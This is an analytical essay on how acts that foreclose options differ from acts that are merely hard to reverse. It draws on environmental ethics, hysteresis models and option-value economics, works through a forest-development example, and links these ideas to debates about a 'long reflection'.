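# What makes an act option-foreclosing rather than merely hard to reverse

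## What does it mean to call an act irreversible?

An act is irreversible, in the ordinary sense, when nobody can afterwards restore the situation that existed before it. The idea has a long history in environmental policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, calls for early action on threats of "serious or irreversible damage". More recently, the idea has become central to a debate about humanity's long-term future. Some writers propose that certain very large acts, such as settling other star systems or launching spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find, should wait until people have worked out what they want the future to be like.

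The usual name for that period of waiting is the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of the idea. In one interview, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a world where people first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Perhaps 10 billion people then spend tens of thousands of years working out what is valuable before they commit to building civilisation in any particular way. In another interview he mentions a million years. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a more modest guess of centuries or more, while ordinary life and most kinds of progress carry on. He offers the Renaissance as a rough model.

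Ord thinks humanity can take some large actions before it finishes this work. In a passage that MichaelA quotes, he says people need to be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each "bold and potentially irreversible action". Ord uses this phrase for any action "that could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of our future trajectory". Lock-in here means an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely than before. MichaelA reads the rule narrowly, so people could still do things that are minor or that they are already very confident are good. The economist Robin Hanson objects to the whole proposal, but even its supporters cannot apply Ord's rule until they know which acts it covers.

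Suppose a company wants to launch a self-copying probe. Its engineers say the launch is reversible because they could send a second craft to disable the probe. A critic says it is irreversible because nothing can change the fact that it happened. Both are using the word in a sense that a dictionary would allow.

Scientific usage does not settle what "irreversible" means either. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that use "reversible" or "irreversible" substantively. Of those 91, 74.7% give no definition. The reviewers also looked at 319 articles that use the words only in passing. More than a third of these contain a warning, and there the word may serve to convey alarm as much as to classify anything.

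### Everything is irreversible, and nothing is

One reason to doubt that any definition of irreversibility will help is that time runs one way, so every loss is in a sense irreversible, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can't get the afternoon back. Even if divorce is easy, it doesn't change the fact that two people were married.

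The argument also applies to doing nothing. Sunstein gives the example of a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska. The oil that would have reached people during those years will not reach them then. By the same reasoning, a century of moral reflection is irreversible, since no one can later use that century to settle the galaxy. In this sense of the word, a rule against irreversible acts would forbid every option, including any way of complying with the rule.

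The opposite conclusion, that almost no act is irreversible, is about as easy to reach, and the literature associates it with Humphrey's *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (2001). Given enough time, energy and resources, people could in principle undo almost any change. They can replant forests and tear up roads. Even extinction, the standard example of a final loss, looks less final to those who hope to recreate vanished species. On this reading, the rule forbids almost nothing. The long reflection makes the problem worse because MacAskill imagines it taking place in a society with far more powerful technology than ours. Such a society could repair more, so fewer acts would count as irreversible.

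"Nothing is irreversible" is the easier of the two claims to reject. It relies on the idea that any act can be reversed in principle, and some acts can't be. In an example from Sunstein, if air pollution kills 200 people a year, no amount of spending can bring them back. Forests, coastlines and the surfaces of planets are less clear-cut, and a rule about large acts will mostly concern things like these.

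Physics helps show how both claims can be true. Buhr and colleagues trace the scientific concept of irreversibility to nineteenth-century thermodynamics, in which large-scale processes are normally irreversible and complete reversibility belongs to idealised mechanics. A melted ice cube can still be refrozen, but the freezer warms the kitchen in the process, so restoring the ice doesn't restore the world. People who say everything is irreversible are thinking of the whole world and its history, while their opponents are thinking of a particular thing in it.

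Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If an act is described so narrowly that it consists of doing exactly what it does at the moment it does it, it is irreversible by definition. He imagines a government that builds a highway in upstate New York in May. The decision is final about what happens to that land that May, but not about what happens to it afterward, because a later government can remove the road.

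This explains the puzzle, but it leaves open which description to use. Gerard Manley Hopkins wrote a poem mourning a row of poplars that had been cut down beside the Thames near Oxford. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, observes that the poplars have been replanted twice since. The loss was temporary if we describe it as the loss of a row of poplars on that stretch of river, but permanent if we describe it as the loss of the trees Hopkins knew. The choice of description depends on what people valued the trees for, not on the trees' physical properties. In a dispute over a launch, each side would probably choose the description that suits it.

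Sunstein suggests that environmentalists use "irreversible" to mean a large change in environmental conditions that is permanent or nearly so, which is narrower than the sense in which every act is irreversible because time moves forward. To justify strong precautions, the change must also be for the worse and big enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. Sunstein recognizes the drawback that irreversibility then becomes a kind of amplifier of harm, and a principle about irreversible harm turns into one about serious harm.

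Including "for the worse" in the definition is an even bigger problem for the long reflection, which assumes that people do not yet know which futures are good. The definition presupposes the knowledge that the waiting was supposed to produce. Sunstein goes on to look for a more distinctive meaning. One candidate is option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. The other is the loss of goods that differ in kind from anything that might replace them.

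### A definition with some content

In *Irreversible loss*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022) considers the objection that irreversibility is an empty notion because all processes are in a certain sense irreversible. He replies that a sensible conception of irreversibility avoids this objection. The general strategy looks right, because a word can have a useful reading even if it also has a useless one. Every object is unique in some sense, for example, but curators still know which of their exhibits they could not replace.

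The latest glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Buhr and colleagues reproduce, calls a disturbed state of a system irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the timescale of interest. Applying this definition requires naming a system, a state for it to return to, a means of return and a period. The loss of an ice sheet that would need many millennia to regrow is irreversible on a scale of centuries, even if the ice sheet would eventually regrow. A lost afternoon doesn't count, because an afternoon is not a state of a system. Since the definition excludes some changes, it answers the objection that the term is empty. It would need some adjustment for deliberate human acts, because people can repair things as well as wait for natural recovery.

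A definition of irreversibility can classify changes consistently and still be little help in deciding which acts to postpone. In *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) compares the loss of the Great Barrier Reef with the filling in of a local pond. The loss of the pond might be just as irreversible, but it worries people much less. He concludes that explaining why irreversible loss is bad requires a theory of what later generations will find valuable. Since nobody knows what ideas of a good life they will hold, such a loss is a problem because it narrows their options, some of which may turn out to be worth more to them. If that is right, irreversibility matters largely because it commonly causes a loss of options.

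### Restoring a state and keeping an option

An *option* is a course of action or an outcome that an agent could still bring about, and an agent's *option set* is all the options she has at a given time. An act *forecloses* an option when it removes that option from someone's option set. More formally, let O(*t*) be the options a person will have at a later time *t* if the act does not happen, and O\*(*t*) the options she will have if it does. The act forecloses option *x* for her at *t* when *x* belongs to O(*t*) but not to O\*(*t*). This definition compares her options with and without the act, rather than before and after it, because some options lapse regardless of what anyone does.

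An act is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state of affairs, and it forecloses an option if it leaves people unable to do something they could have done before. Acts often do both. If someone burns the only copy of her grandmother's recipe book, nobody can restore it, and her family can never cook from it again.

Extracting a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it forecloses no significant option, because the patient eats and talks as before. Strictly, it does remove the option of having the tooth. Any irreversible act that somebody could have left undone likewise removes the option of staying in the old state. So "irreversible but not foreclosing" has to mean that the act removes only the old state, and that losing it makes no real difference to what anyone can do or would want to do.

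Missing a deadline forecloses an option even though there is nothing to restore. Westeren describes a student who has been offered a graduate place and has two weeks to register and pay fees that the university will not refund. If she lets the two weeks pass, her savings, her qualifications, the university and the empty place are unchanged, but she no longer has permission to start the degree this year. Only the university could reopen registration. Westeren uses the case to show that paying too early also has a drawback, because a student who pays on the first day cannot keep the money if bad news about her future salary arrives the week after.

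A rule against irreversible acts would cover the burned book and the tooth but not the deadline, while a rule against foreclosing options would cover the book and the deadline and could exclude the tooth. The second rule seems closer to what Ord wants. His sentence treats "potentially irreversible" and "could plausibly lock in" as equivalent, which they are not, but in another passage that MichaelA quotes, he proposes minimising lock-in as a guiding principle and rephrases this as preserving our options. An older rule in environmental ethics also combines the two ideas. Buhr and colleagues cite the philosopher Holmes Rolston's 1989 "reversibility maxim", which holds that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that prevents them from later restoring it if they wish. This reads as a rule about restoring a state, but the words "if we later wish" make it a rule about keeping an option.

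Restating the definition in terms of options does not solve the tennis problem. When Jones walks on to the court, he loses the option of working this afternoon, which counts as foreclosing an option under the definition above. His case differs from the others in degree. Jones can do the work tomorrow, which is as good for nearly every purpose. The student can perhaps apply again but would lose a year, and nobody can ever cook from the burned book again.

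Anyone who wants a usable test for large acts has to decide how finely to divide up options, so that losing an afternoon does not count as much as losing a planet, and how to measure the loss. They also have to say whether "cannot be reversed" means that the laws of nature rule out a reversal or only that it would take more resources than the people concerned have. Finally, they have to decide whose options count. Walkers by the Thames have poplars again today, but anyone who died before the new trees grew up lost that walk for good.

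An act can open options as well as close them. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, discusses a proposal to dam the North Sea and turn it into a freshwater lake, which would deprive some people of their livelihoods and offer others new ones. She regards irreversible consequences as less worrying when they create new opportunities or when compensation is possible, and more worrying when they only diminish what later people can do. A test for option-foreclosing acts therefore has to settle whether gains of one kind can cancel losses of another. Ord adds that some options, such as deliberate extinction, would remove nearly all the others if anybody took them, so a policy of keeping every option open may defeat itself. The test also needs a threshold, because even having a child is irreversible and changes what many people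 can do for a century or more. A test that required prospective parents to wait for the end of the long reflection would be useless.

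## When is an act impossible to undo, and when only costly?

Calling an act irreversible can mean two things. An act is irreversible in principle when no agent could undo it with any resources, because logic or the laws of nature rule it out. It is irreversible in practice when someone could undo it, but not at a cost or within a time that the people concerned can bear. Kahn and O'Neill, an economist and an environmental scientist, draw a similar line between physical and economic irreversibility. They treat the extinction of a species as physically irreversible, but not mercury in lake-bed sediment, since somebody with enough money could dredge it up.

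Besides money, people may lack information, a technique or the agreement of others, and these obstacles change in different ways over time.

### What stands in the way

Logic and physical law set the firmest limits on what people can undo. If Jones played tennis yesterday, nobody can make that false, and nobody can recall a radio signal, because nothing can overtake it. Burning coal is a less obvious case. Chemists could in principle turn the carbon dioxide back into solid carbon, but they would need at least as much energy from another source as the fire gave out, so they couldn't remake the coal and still have a net energy gain from burning it.

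Lost information is a different sort of obstacle. If a novelist dies and her executor burns the only manuscript of her last book, a book of the same length would be cheap to print, but nobody would know which letters to print. If the novel had 500,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, there are 30 to the power of 500,000 possible texts, a number with more than 738,000 digits. Even if a machine could print them all, nobody could pick out the right one. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for this kind of case. He calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if what people can do is not enough, and he adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

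It seems safe to treat the novel as gone in principle. The ash, smoke and light from the fire may still carry traces of the text, but some of that light has already left for space, beyond recovery, and no known method could read the rest. The harder problem is knowing when information is really gone. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that crumble when anyone tries to unroll them. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used X-ray scans and image-analysis software to read passages inside unopened scrolls. The ink had survived, but people had lacked a technique for reading it.

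The resources needed to undo an act can be an obstacle even when the information and the physics pose no problem. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, describe the melting of the Greenland ice sheet as perfectly reversible given unlimited time and resources. The ice sheet holds about 2,700 trillion tonnes of ice, and water gives off 334 kilojoules per kilogram as it freezes. Refreezing it all would therefore mean removing roughly 9 × 10²³ joules of heat, or nearly 1,500 times the energy the world uses in a year. Refrigeration can move several joules of heat for each joule of work, which might reduce the energy needed to a few centuries of the world's entire supply. Restoring the ice sheet would also mean lifting the water back onto the land. In a colder climate, snowfall could rebuild the ice sheet without this effort, but it would take thousands of years.

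Finally, people may together have the means to undo an act but fail to cooperate. Pols and Romijn mention large-scale deforestation that a local community cannot repair but a coordinated international effort could. They also discuss laws against gay people, which the people they harm cannot repeal themselves, although a government could do so quickly. They argue that policymakers should treat such a law as permanent unless it has an expiry date. This seems right for a community deciding how to live under the law. It is less clear for an outside observer, who might say that the law is easy to reverse but the rulers are unwilling to do so.

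Coordination matters for stopping an act as well as for repairing its effects. *Reversible experiments*, a paper on burying nuclear waste deep underground, counts a technology as reversible only if people can stop developing it and can undo its undesirable consequences. The paper concludes that deep burial is not reversible by this standard, partly because it would be difficult to stop. Showing that workers could dig the waste up again therefore addresses only the second condition.

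Most real cases involve more than one obstacle to reversal. Even when none applies, undoing the act may be morally wrong, for instance if it would mean killing someone the act brought into existence.

### Extinction and de-extinction

Buhr and colleagues list extinction among the changes that cannot be reversed, but they add that supporters of de-extinction, the attempt to recreate vanished species, claim they can reverse even this. Buhr and colleagues take this as a sign that irreversibility can depend, at least in theory, on people's motivation and technology.

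Attempts to reverse extinction have had mixed results so far. The last Pyrenean ibex, a wild mountain goat, died in 2000, but scientists had frozen some of her cells. In 2003 a team in Spain used them to produce a clone, which died of a lung defect within minutes of birth. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced the birth of three "dire wolf" pups. Dire wolves died out more than 10,000 years ago. Colossal had made 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolf cells, guided by DNA from fossils, and then cloned the cells. The two species' genomes differ at millions of points, and the company's chief scientist later described the pups as grey wolves with 20 edits.

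The ibex team had a complete set of the animal's genes but no reliable technique, so its failure is weak evidence of what a better laboratory could do. The dire wolf project was missing some of the information it needed. Fossils preserve much of the animal's genome, but whatever young wolves learned from their packs disappeared with the last pack. Even more is missing for most dinosaurs, because no one has recovered any of their DNA.

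So extinctions can fall into different classes of irreversibility, and can move between them. Better cloning could change the ibex's extinction from practically irreversible to merely expensive to reverse. But if a freezer fails and a species' only surviving cells rot, an extinction that a future technique might have reversed becomes one that no technique can reverse.

Whether de-extinction restores the species depends on what people wanted back, as with Hopkins's poplars. An ecologist who wants a large predator in a certain valley might accept an edited grey wolf, but someone who valued dire wolves as a lineage with its own history would not, however much gene editing improved.

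### Three senses and a sliding scale

Some of the confusion arises because different professions apply the word "irreversible" to different things. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. For each, he asks what kind of thing it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

Physicists, doctors and economists use the word "irreversible" differently. Physicists apply it to processes, such as the cooling of a cup of coffee, without implying that they are good or bad. Doctors apply it to a patient's condition, such as hearing loss, to mean that the patient will not return to health. This use relies on a view of what health is, and doctors are unlikely to call a cure "irreversible". Economists apply the word to decisions, especially investments. For example, a company that builds a factory around machinery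 nobody else wants cannot get its money back by selling the factory.

A writer can slide between these senses without noticing. The melting of an ice sheet is irreversible in the physicist's sense, but so is making tea, so irreversibility in that sense is no reason for alarm. The alarm comes from the medical sense, in which the planet is like a patient who won't recover. A rule about which acts should wait probably needs something closer to the economic sense, because it has to apply to decisions and count the cost of going back. *A Conceptualisation of Irreversibility for Sustainable Development* (Jodoin, 2024) took up the concept again seventeen years after Manson's paper.

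In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, the economist Aviel Verbruggen (2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, defining it as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system. His scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Street planning can illustrate the scale. A city that paints a cycle lane stays flexible, because it can repaint the road next year. If it builds a tramway, it is more rigid, since removing the tracks would take years and a large budget. If it lets developers build over the only route a tramway could follow, it has all but precluded a tramway.

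Verbruggen uses three variables to place a case more precisely: how long the effects last, what revoking the action would cost, and how far something else can replace what people have lost. In practice, the third has to be settled first, because nobody can price the replacement of a felled oak before deciding whether any mature oak will do or only that one. Verbruggen thinks that once this is settled, the cost of revoking an action can measure how revocable it is, and he stresses that this cost changes over time.

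The law and economics paper *Reversal Costs* by Mielniczuk and Pi (2016) uses "reversal costs" to mean the costs of undoing a decision, and argues that they figure in the background of all decision-making. An act is practically irreversible whenever undoing it would cost more than the people concerned can spend at the time. Suppose a gardener plants an invasive weed that would cost £100 to clear today, and the cost doubles every year. Clearing it would cost £819,200 after 13 years and £1,638,400 after 14. If the town can spend at most £1 million, the planting becomes practically irreversible in the fourteenth year, although no law of nature has changed and no information has been lost. A cheap new herbicide could make it reversible again.

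Pols and Romijn object that definitions like Verbruggen's, which focus on how a system functions, may overlook things that people value for their own sake. If engineers rebuilt the Eiffel Tower after its destruction, or if another large herbivore took over the role of the Javan rhinoceros, the replacement would restore the function but not the original. The objection has some force against his definition but less against his account of substitutability, which explicitly depends on how much weight people give to strict identity and to function.

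### Why the way back can be harder than the way out

In many systems, removing the cause of a change does not undo the change. These systems show *hysteresis*, which means their state depends on their history as well as on present conditions. An ice sheet's surface, for example, is high up, where the air is cold, and this helps the ice survive. As the ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Once the ice has gone, snow falls on low, warm ground. Regrowing the ice sheet may therefore require a colder climate than the one in which it used to be stable.

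A simple equation shows how this works. Let *x* be the state of a system and *h* the outside pressure on it, and suppose that *x* changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *h* + *x* − *x*³.

When *h* is 0, the system can rest at *x* = −1 or at *x* = +1, like a ball that can lie in either of two valleys separated by a ridge. Raising *h* tilts the landscape to the right. A ball in the left-hand valley stays there until *h* passes about 0.385, when that valley disappears and the ball rolls into the other one. Lowering *h* to 0 brings the left-hand valley back, but the ball stays in the right-hand one unless *h* falls below about −0.385.

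Reversing a change can take a much larger push than causing it. If *h* starts at 0.3, a rise of 0.085 tips the system into a new state. To get it back, somebody has to lower *h* to 0.685 below its starting value, which is about eight times the original push. If *h* has a minimum, lowering it may not be enough to restore the original state. For example, farmers can't reduce the fertiliser they put into a lake below zero. If the minimum for that lake is *h* = 0, it will stay in its new state even if they stop using fertiliser completely, unless someone finds another way to act on it, such as removing the polluted sediment.

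Scientists disagree about whether to call this irreversible. Buhr and colleagues quote the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, who defines a change as irreversible if the system does not recover when the pressure returns to its earlier level, and a larger change is needed. By that definition, the ball's move is irreversible even if it is fairly easy to push back. They also describe a study of grassland turning into juniper woodland that separates truly irreversible changes from hysteretic ones. Another study in their review, by Rosier and colleagues (2021), calls one kind of change "irreversible" and the other "permanently irreversible". Rosier and colleagues add that, without prior knowledge of a system, researchers generally cannot tell whether it has crossed a tipping point until they reverse the pressure and see what happens. This is a problem for any rule that requires people to identify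 such acts in advance.

Human institutions can make the return harder. Ruhl (2007), in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, discusses problems in which huge numbers of agents resist change and one system is entangled with others. He uses the term "high-resistance irreversibility" for cases where the effort of getting back on track, assuming anyone could work out how, may exceed a society's social and economic capacity. He also insists that irreversibility in this sense is neutral, since a society might be glad that it cannot slip back.

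### Relative to what?

The review by Buhr and colleagues also found that scientists use "irreversible" in two senses. Some use it in a *relative* sense, for a change that won't reverse on a timescale that matters to people but may over a longer one. Others use it in a *categorical* sense, for a final event after which no return is possible. The review's examples of the categorical sense are extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution. Water pollution seems out of place in that list, because people have cleaned up some very dirty rivers. Some changes that scientists treat as final may be final only with today's tools and budgets.

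In the relative sense, whether a change is irreversible depends on the timescale chosen. Just over half of the articles give one, ranging from decades to millennia, while 18.7% are vague or give none. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth assessment report compared the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to become disturbed, whereas the sixth compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". If a forest burns in a day and grows back in 40 years, its loss is irreversible by the older wording, because 40 years is far longer than a day, but reversible by the newer wording for anyone thinking in centuries.

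Some of the articles call an effect "irreversible" when those involved have judged it too costly to reverse. This presents a judgment about cost as a fact, so a reader who would disagree with the judgment can't tell that one was made.

A survey of usage can show that the word is ambiguous, but not which meaning people should adopt or which changes they could undo. This one covers English-language natural science articles published between 1997 and 2023. It leaves out books and research on linked social and ecological systems, where cost and politics would probably appear more often as obstacles. The reviewers did not search for synonyms such as "irretrievable". They accept that specialists may share a definition without writing it down, so a missing definition does not prove that a scientist was confused.

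### Does only strict impossibility matter?

One might object that a rule about large acts should cover only what is irreversible in principle, because later generations will probably be richer and more skilful and can repair whatever physics and the surviving information allow. An advantage of this view is that an act's classification would not change with every new technique or budget.

However, asking whether an act is irreversible in principle picks out the wrong acts. Jones's afternoon of tennis can never be recovered, while a melted Greenland ice sheet could in principle be restored. A rule based on this test would be useless because it would forbid playing tennis and allow melting the ice sheet.

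The usual reply is that people live and plan on human timescales, and Pols and Romijn build this into their definition. A change is irreversible *for a party* if its effects will probably last at least that party's lifetime, the party cannot acquire the means to undo them, and the change either destroys something the party has reason to think irreplaceable or creates something with no equivalent. Their example is the 99-year land leases that Tanzania's government granted to foreign investors. These leases will outlast the farmers who used the land, though not the country itself.

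One odd consequence is that the same change can be irreversible for one person and reversible for another. If a landslide closes a mountain path for 15 years, a woman of 85 has probably lost it for good, while her granddaughter has not. This describes each woman's loss fairly, but it means that nobody can classify the landslide as reversible or irreversible without saying for whom.

The reply that appeals to human timescales also needs adjusting for the long reflection. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000. If humanity deliberated for tens of thousands of years, as MacAskill imagines, damage that took 3,000 years to repair could be gone before anyone had to decide what to do with the galaxy, though a hundred generations would have lived with it.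 If the deliberation took only a few centuries, as Ord guesses, the damage would outlast it.

A society that leaves repairs to later generations may also leave them fewer resources for the work. Pols and Romijn observe that irreversible harms often reduce a community's ability to recover from the next harm. In the notation above, the damage raises *C* and also lowers *B*. The techniques needed for the repairs may also never be developed. Buhr and colleagues raise a similar concern about plans to reverse global warming by removing carbon dioxide from the air, which still lack robust evidence.

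Practical irreversibility must therefore count as foreclosing an option, but the claim should state who would undo the act, by when and with what means. The stricter notion still helps in deciding what to do before acting. If cost or technique is the only obstacle to undoing the act, waiting may remove it. If the act would destroy information, later progress can't reverse it, but keeping a copy is often easy. The executor could have photographed the manuscript before burning it, and people could try to bring back the ibex only because someone had frozen a few of its cells.

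## What is lost when an option is closed?

The frozen cells of the Pyrenean ibex were worth keeping before anyone knew whether cloning would work. They had *option value*, because they kept a choice open while scientists learned more. In Sunstein's simpler example, an investor might buy land that contains gold even though mining it would currently cost more than the gold would fetch. She can mine if the cost falls and leave the gold alone if it doesn't, and being able to decide later makes the land worth something to her today.

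### Acting before the facts are in

The economic argument dates from 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging while the value of each choice is still uncertain. They concluded that anyone assessing an irreversible decision should reduce its expected benefits to reflect the options it removes. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

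Fisher later set out three conditions for the argument: the costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative must be irreversible. Waiting only delays the same uncertain choice if people will never know more than they do now, and they have no need to wait if they can act now and undo any mistake without loss.

Suppose a council owns a forest and can develop it now or in ten years. Developing now brings in 10 at once (say, in millions of pounds). After that, the development turns out to be worth either a further 50 or a loss of 60, perhaps because the trees were protecting the town from floods. The two outcomes are equally likely, and a study will establish the truth before the ten years are up. If the council develops now and can't go back, the expected value is

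10 + ½ × 50 − ½ × 60 = 5.

Developing now is worth 5 and never developing is worth 0, so a council that thinks these are its only choices will develop now. If it waits for the study, it gives up the first 10, but it can then develop if the news is good and refrain if the news is bad. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 0 = 25. By developing now, the council gives up a position worth 25 for one worth 5.

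Waiting costs the council 10 and avoids a loss of 60 half the time. The possible gain of 50 doesn't affect the decision, because the council can collect it either way. If the chance of the bad outcome is *q*, waiting avoids an average loss of 60*q*, so it is the better choice whenever *q* is more than one in six.

The same reasoning applies when the uncertainty is about the forest instead of the development. In an OECD example, farmers know roughly what crops the cleared land would produce, but not whether the forest contains very valuable genetic information.

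Option value can be small and still change the decision. In 1996 the economists Albers, Fisher and Hanemann applied this method to Khao Yai National Park in Thailand, with three 12-year planning periods. If planners ignored what they would learn over time, the best plan was to clear one of two inner plots of forest for farms and plantations. If they took the learning into account, the best plan was to keep both. Option value made up 1.6% of the land's total value, but counting it doubled the area that stayed as parkland.

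### Putting a price on going back

So far the council's development has been final. Suppose instead that, once the study is in, the council can undo the development at a cost *c* and so avoid the loss of 60. It will do this after bad news if *c* is less than 60. Developing now is then worth

10 + ½ × 50 − ½ × *c* = 35 − *c*/2.

| Cost of undoing | Would the council undo a bad development? | Value of developing now | Value of waiting |
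| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Yes | 35 | 25 |
| 10 | Yes | 30 | 25 |
| 20 | Yes | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | Yes | 15 | 25 |
| 60 | Either way costs the same | 5 | 25 |
| 100 | No | 5 | 25 |

If undoing costs less than 20, the council should develop now. If it costs between 20 and 60, the council should wait, even though undoing a bad development would still pay. From 60 upwards, undoing never pays, and developing now is worth 5, the same as when nobody could undo it. Raising the cost from 100 to a million, or making restoration physically impossible, would not change the council's decision.

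An act that is merely hard to reverse can leave people no better off than one that forecloses the option, and they can calculate the reversal cost at which this happens. A council facing a cost of 100 still has the option of restoring the forest, but the option is worthless to it because it would rather bear the loss.

Whether an act would be worth undoing is a poor guide to whether it should wait, because the worse the harm, the more an act can cost to undo and still count as reversible. If the bad outcome were a loss of 600, the council would pay up to 600 to undo it. At a restoration cost of 500, a rule that delayed only acts not worth undoing would therefore allow the council to develop now, even though doing so would be worth −215.

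The lower figure, 20, is more useful. It is the gain from acting early divided by the chance of regretting it (10 ÷ ½), and it stays the same whether the loss is 60 or 600. If the chance of regret fell to one in ten, the figure would rise to 100, and a council facing a loss of 60 should develop now even if it could never go back.

People can also change the cost of undoing an act. Zhao and Zilberman (1999), in *Irreversibility and Restoration in Natural Resource Development*, argue that when restoration is possible at a cost, developers choose how irreversible their development is. Suppose the council could reduce its restoration cost from 40 to 10 by storing the topsoil and collecting seeds before felling anything. The value of developing now would rise from 15 to 30. Since waiting is worth 25, the council could spend up to 5 on these measures and still do at least as well as by waiting.

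The prospect of new information is therefore not always a reason to hold back. If undoing costs 10, developing now is worth 30 with the study and 5 without it, because without the study the council would not know when to undo the development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect Henry described holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails, for instance, when people are very unwilling to accept less consumption now in return for more later.

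### Sunk costs, and two figures for one forest

Companies often spend money they can't get back, which is called a *sunk cost*. A company can sell bonds it owns, but it can't recover last year's advertising budget, and it will get back only part of what it paid for its computers. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), the economist Robert Pindyck points out that firms can usually delay such spending while they wait for news about prices and costs. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to wait, and it should count the value of that chance as part of the cost of investing. Climate precautions have sunk costs too, which is why Pindyck finds that irreversibility can be a reason either to delay them or to take them early.

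Environmental economists and investment theorists developed these ideas separately, and the ideas don't measure quite the same thing. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) explains the difference. The *quasi-option value* of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. In the forest example, waiting is worth 25 with the study and 0 without it, so the quasi-option value is 25. The option value that Pindyck and his co-author Avinash Dixit use is how much the council gains from being able to wait and learn instead of facing a now-or-never choice. Its best result is 25 if it can wait and learn and 5 if it can't, so this option value is 20.

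Confusing the two values can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose developing now brought in 20 at the start instead of 10. Development would then have an expected value of 15, and waiting would still be worth 25. The quasi-option value would still be 25, but the Dixit–Pindyck value would fall to 10. An official who subtracted that 10 from 15 would get a positive number and fell the trees, although waiting was worth more. The official would have counted the 15 twice, because the Dixit–Pindyck value already subtracts it from the 25.

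Traeger's rule for the quasi-option value is to go ahead only if the project's expected value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to start later without learning anything. The value of being able to start later is 0 here, because starting late without the study would mean an expected loss of 5.

### What waiting can teach

All this assumes that the study is always right. If it is right with probability *a*, and the council follows its advice, waiting is worth 55*a* − 30. At 60% reliability, waiting is worth 3, which is less than the 5 from developing now. At 75% it is worth 11.25, and waiting is the better choice above about 64%. So anyone proposing to delay a large act needs to explain what people expect to find out during the delay, and how reliably.

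Supporters of the long reflection hope that people will learn about values as well as facts. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, observe that standard decision theory allows for uncertainty about facts but treats values as fixed. They extend it so that people can refine their values too, and prove a theorem about this refinement that parallels the standard result on the value of information. The council, for example, might know everything about the floods and still be unsure how much a wild forest matters for its own sake. The +50 and −60 could be two conclusions it reaches after thinking about that. But the theorem doesn't show that every change of values is an improvement. If the council spent the ten years listening to lobbyists, its values might change without its judgement improving.

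Sometimes people learn simply because time passes and nothing goes wrong. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, model a society whose activity brings benefits today but adds to a stock, such as carbon dioxide in the air. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe may strike at any time. The tipping point is either at zero, in which case society has already crossed it, or at some higher level. Let *q* be the initial probability that society has crossed it and Δ the yearly rate at which catastrophe then strikes. After *t* years without a catastrophe, the probability has fallen to

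*q*e^(−Δ*t*) / (1 − *q* + *q*e^(−Δ*t*)).

If *q* starts at 50% and Δ is 0.05, the probability is 38% after ten years and 27% after twenty. A society that would reach a certain stock in ten years at full speed could take twenty at half speed, and it would know more about the danger when it got there. Guillouet and Martimort call this *pseudo-learning* because nobody receives a direct signal. It gives the society another reason for caution besides the usual one, that each addition to the stock brings it closer to the higher tipping point.

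The second half of the paper deals with officials who serve briefly and arrive with fixed beliefs, ignoring the evidence from earlier years of survival. Officials who are too pessimistic can be too reckless, because an official who is sure that society has already crossed the tipping point sees no reason for further restraint. Guillouet and Martimort show that a temporary cap on early activity then helps, provided the higher tipping point is either close enough or far enough away. If officials are too optimistic, a minimum level of activity may be better than a cap. They offer the cap as a second-best rule because no constitution can spell out the ideal policy for every situation. This gives some support to a blunt rule about early acts during a long reflection, which a great many officials would oversee in turn. The model is simple, though, and whether the rule should be a cap or a minimum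 depends on which mistake the officials make.

An option is also worth less if the person who inherits it will use it badly. Suppose the next council will develop the forest whatever the study finds. Waiting is then worth ½ × 50 − ½ × 60 = −5, and the present council would do better to develop now. If it could bind its successor to act on the study, waiting would be worth 25 again and would be the better choice. People therefore sometimes have good reason to close an option deliberately. Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up flexibility *precommitment value*, and his examples include constitutions and Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

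### The loss of something unique

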